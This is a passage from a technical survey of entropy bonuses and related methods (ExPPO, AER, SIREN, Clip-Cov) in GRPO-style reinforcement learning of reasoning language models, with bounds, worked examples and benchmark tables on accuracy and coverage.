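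Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, adapts the linear bound on the optimality gap to this setting. If answers have at most H tokens, the vocabulary has |A| tokens, and N different answers to a problem are optimal, the loss due to the bonus is at most

λ(H log|A| − log N).

For answers of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an entropy weight λ of 0.001, the bound λH log|A| on the loss in return is 11.5, although the reward cannot exceed 1. If ten tokens were equally good at every position, the bound would be only a fifth lower. In either case, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require a weight of about 0.00001.

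Shen also tested the effect in an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. The bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

The bound applies to entropy in the reward, so it does not directly cover the update-only bonus in GRPO, but a rough calculation suggests that this bonus can fail too. Suppose only one of 100,000 tokens can lead to a correct answer, and the model succeeds with probability q after choosing it. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, the model settles on choosing this token with odds of exp(q/β) to 99,999. At β = 0.005, the choice is practically certain if q is 0.5, but its probability is only 18% if q is 0.05. The earlier example with 1,000 actions has the same kind of threshold, but here q depends on the bonus, because randomness at later positions lowers q at earlier ones, which then become more random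 too.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed such a cascade in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with β = 0.005, and its entropy had exploded by step 40. The probabilities for the first token of an answer had become nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, and the model wrote mostly meaningless text. This did not happen at β = 0.001.

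Recovering from such a state is difficult under GRPO, because when every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and only the bonus still has a gradient. In a run by Yu and colleagues without an entropy bonus, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. Most updates around that time had no differences in reward to learn from.

### Which variety the bonus rewards

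The entropy of complete answers has three parts. If p is the probability that an answer Y to problem q is correct, then

H(Y|q) = h(p) + p H(Y|correct, q) + (1 − p) H(Y|wrong, q),

where h(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. The three terms are the uncertainty over success, the variety among correct answers and the variety among failures. Only variety among correct answers is clearly desirable. Uncertainty over success is greatest at p = 0.5, so a bonus on this total rewards a model for becoming less reliable on problems it already solves.

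Jin and colleagues illustrate this with two policies that each choose among four kinds of answer, two correct and two wrong. Policy A gives the correct kinds probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01 and the wrong kinds 0.25 each. Policy B gives the correct kinds 0.25 each and the wrong kinds 0.49 and 0.01.

| Part of the entropy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty over success | 0.69 | 0.69 |
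| Variety among correct answers, times p | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Variety among failures, times 1 − p | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.09 | 1.09 |

Policies A and B have the same return and the same entropy, so L is the same for both at any weight. But policy A almost never gives one of the two correct kinds of answer, while policy B gives both equally often.

This decomposition applies to the entropy of whole answers. The average token entropy that training software reports has no separate term for uncertainty over success. It is the average for correct answers and the average for wrong ones, weighted by how often each occurs, so the bonus can increase it by increasing either average.

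### Accuracy and success within several attempts

Researchers evaluate these models by accuracy and coverage. Accuracy, or pass@1, is the probability that a single answer is correct, and corresponds to J. Coverage, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its coverage on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

On a single problem, coverage rises and falls with the success rate p, so variety among correct answers does not affect it. Over a set of problems, accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model always solves an easy problem and never solves a hard one. If an entropy bonus lowers its success rate on the easy problem to 90% and raises it on the hard one to 5%, average accuracy falls from 50% to 47.5%, while average coverage with 32 attempts rises from 50% to 90%.

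Training without an entropy bonus can raise average accuracy without raising coverage. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 33.1% to 46.0%, but coverage with 32 attempts fell from 66.6% to 66.0%.

Published accuracies probably understate the return lost through noise. Training normally samples from the model's full distribution, but in tests researchers often sharpen the distribution and discard the least likely tokens, or always take the most likely token. This removes much of the randomness that a bonus adds, as it did when Ahmed and colleagues switched off their robots' noise. Nobody knows the best possible policy for these models either, so the experiments compare training methods and do not measure the optimality gap.

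### Results with a fixed coefficient

Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients for the entropy bonus. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus had little effect on entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. At 0.005 entropy stayed stable, but accuracy was no better than in the other runs. The same value ruined Jiang and colleagues' model, so a coefficient that is safe in one set-up may not be in another.

Shen obtained small gains over GRPO by adding a fixed bonus when training two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Average accuracy on six test sets rose by 0.3 percentage points for one model and 0.9 for the other. The bonus also reduced the GPU-hours needed to match GRPO's best score, from 57 to 49 for one model and from 237 to 215 for the other. These gains fit the idea that a bonus makes optimisation easier, but they are too small to be strong evidence.

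Jin and colleagues compared GRPO, GRPO with a bonus of 0.001, and their own method, ExPPO, on three models. ExPPO changes the advantages instead of adding entropy to the objective:

1. Calculate each answer's surprisal, which is the negative log-probability per token.
2. Compare it with the rest of the group and convert the difference into a score u between −1 and 1, positive for unusual answers.
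3. Add 0.2 × |A| × g × u to the advantage A. The gate g is the group's failure rate for unusual answers and its success rate for common ones.
4. Rescale the group's advantages so that the total of their absolute values stays about the same.

When 4 of 16 answers are correct, the advantage of an unusual correct answer (u = 0.8) rises from 1.73 to 1.94 before the rescaling. The advantage of an equally unusual wrong answer rises from −0.58 to −0.51. ExPPO therefore still penalises unusual wrong answers, though less severely, whereas an entropy bonus can favour them.

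In one test, the models had to find combinations of coins with a given total value. The problems had several correct answers, and each model gave 128 answers to each of 64 problems.

| Model | Training method | Correct answers | Problems solved at least once | Distinct correct answers per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 6.5% | 57 | 1.75 |
| | GRPO with bonus | 9.7% | 59 | 1.91 |
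| | ExPPO | 33.5% | 64 | 4.17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GRPO | 98.4% | 64 | 5.42 |
| | GRPO with bonus | 0.02% | 1 | 0.02 |
| | ExPPO | 97.7% | 64 | 6.02 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GRPO | 0.9% | 22 | 0.44 |
| | GRPO with bonus | 0.5% | 9 | 0.22 |
| | ExPPO | 2.3% | 33 | 0.70 |

The bonus helped the largest model slightly but made the smallest much worse. On four sets of mathematics and science problems, Qwen2.5-7B had a coverage of 44.9% before training, 38.1% after GRPO, 41.1% with the bonus and 46.1% with ExPPO. On four tests outside the training subject, the corresponding figures were 76.0%, 59.5%, 67.7% and 77.0%. The bonus therefore prevented some, but not all, of the loss of coverage that GRPO caused in this model.

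The Qwen2.5-7B figures come from one trained model per method, so they do not show how much results vary between training runs. Jin and colleagues used the same bonus coefficient for all three models, and a smaller one might not have harmed Qwen3-0.6B.

Their experiment on predicting the output of computer programs is more reliable, because they trained Phi-3.5-mini three times with each method. Compared with GRPO, the bonus raised coverage from 85.9% to 86.5% and lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 74.6%. Both differences are small but much larger than the spread between runs. ExPPO slightly improved both measures, to 86.7% and 75.5%.

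### Adapting the coefficient

The best entropy coefficient depends on how hard the problems are. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on easy school problems and, separately, on competition problems. Larger coefficients improved accuracy on the competition problems and lowered it on the school problems, but at a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both.

Their method, adaptive entropy regularisation (AER), therefore gives each problem its own coefficient. If g is the share of correct answers in the group, the coefficient is

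α · max(0, 0.2 − g) / 0.2.

A problem with no correct answers gets the full α, one with 10% correct gets half, and one with 20% or more gets none. A feedback rule similar to soft actor-critic's adjusts α to keep the model's entropy near 40% of its initial value. The target is relative because initial entropy varies greatly between models and data sets.

The table gives average accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model on the four mathematics sets.

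| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.0% |
| With a tuned fixed coefficient | 48.8% |
| With coefficients that depend on difficulty | 53.7% |
| With a target entropy | 53.5% |
| With both (AER) | 55.4% |

AER also raised coverage with 32 attempts from 66.0% to 76.0%, so in this experiment the higher coverage did not come with lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found slightly higher accuracy, 55.8%, when they restricted the bonus to problems with no correct answers in the group, where GRPO itself has no gradient. As in the 15-tile corridor, the bonus appears to be most useful where the reward gives no signal.

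### Restricting the bonus to some tokens

Other methods keep the bonus away from useless tokens. SIREN, Jiang and colleagues' method, calculates entropy only over the smallest set of tokens that together have a given share of the probability. It also leaves out positions where entropy is low, since uncertainty there seldom affects the reasoning. It then penalises the squared difference between the remaining entropy and its initial value, instead of rewarding ever more entropy.

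On five sets of mathematics problems, SIREN averaged 46.1% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. With majority votes over 8 or 32 answers, accuracy was 54.6% for SIREN and 48.7% for Dr.GRPO. An ordinary entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 gave an average accuracy of 44.5%, or 49.2% with majority votes.

The entropy target was the most important part of SIREN. Without it, entropy rose too far even at a coefficient of 0.0001, and accuracy fell to 30.6%. With the target but without the restrictions on tokens and positions, majority-vote accuracy still improved to 52.3%, but single-answer accuracy was 43.6%, slightly below Dr.GRPO. The restrictions therefore seem to have turned the extra variety into better single answers.

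Shen's method, AEnt, leaves out the quarter or third of the vocabulary that is least likely under the model and adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy within a chosen range. It improved average accuracy over GRPO by 1.8 and 2.8 points on the two small models. The reason is unclear, since removing a third of 100,000 tokens lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.5 to 11.1, so Shen's bound hardly changes. In a separate test, a constant coefficient gave similar accuracy to the adaptive one, but entropy rose sharply partway through training and the answers became longer and more repetitive.

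### Slowing the loss of entropy without a bonus

Since a few tokens cause much of the fall in entropy, a designer can also limit the updates on those tokens. Cui and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Clip-Cov ignores the gradient from 0.02% of tokens, picked at random from those with high covariance. KL-Cov penalises changes in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. It compares the new policy with the one that produced the current batch, so the penalty disappears once the policy stops changing. Unlike an entropy bonus, the penalty does not pull the final policy away from the one with the highest return.

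On seven test sets, KL-Cov raised average accuracy from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Clip-Cov did almost as well, but its later results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured 55.0% accuracy for it on their 8-billion-parameter model, only 0.4 points below AER, while Jiang and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than Dr.GRPO. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the run that collapsed to 0.2% used Clip-Cov on the larger model.

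Clip-Higher relaxes PPO's limit on how much a token's probability can rise in one update, which mostly helps unlikely tokens in correct answers. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) argues that Clip-Higher has advantages over an entropy bonus for this kind of training. The paper also attributes nearly all the gains in reasoning to the minority of tokens with high entropy, where the text can branch. Cui and colleagues found that Clip-Higher helped early in training but later became unstable.

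Two other methods treat tokens differently according to their entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to each token's advantage, so the model learns more from uncertain choices, but the term adds no gradient that directly raises entropy. When Zhang and colleagues tested this method on the smaller model, its accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 43.9% for plain GRPO. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies its strongest KL penalty to tokens with low entropy and high covariance.

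Raising the sampling temperature during training flattens the token probabilities, which makes sampling more random. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), earlier work found that this delays the collapse of entropy but does not prevent it.
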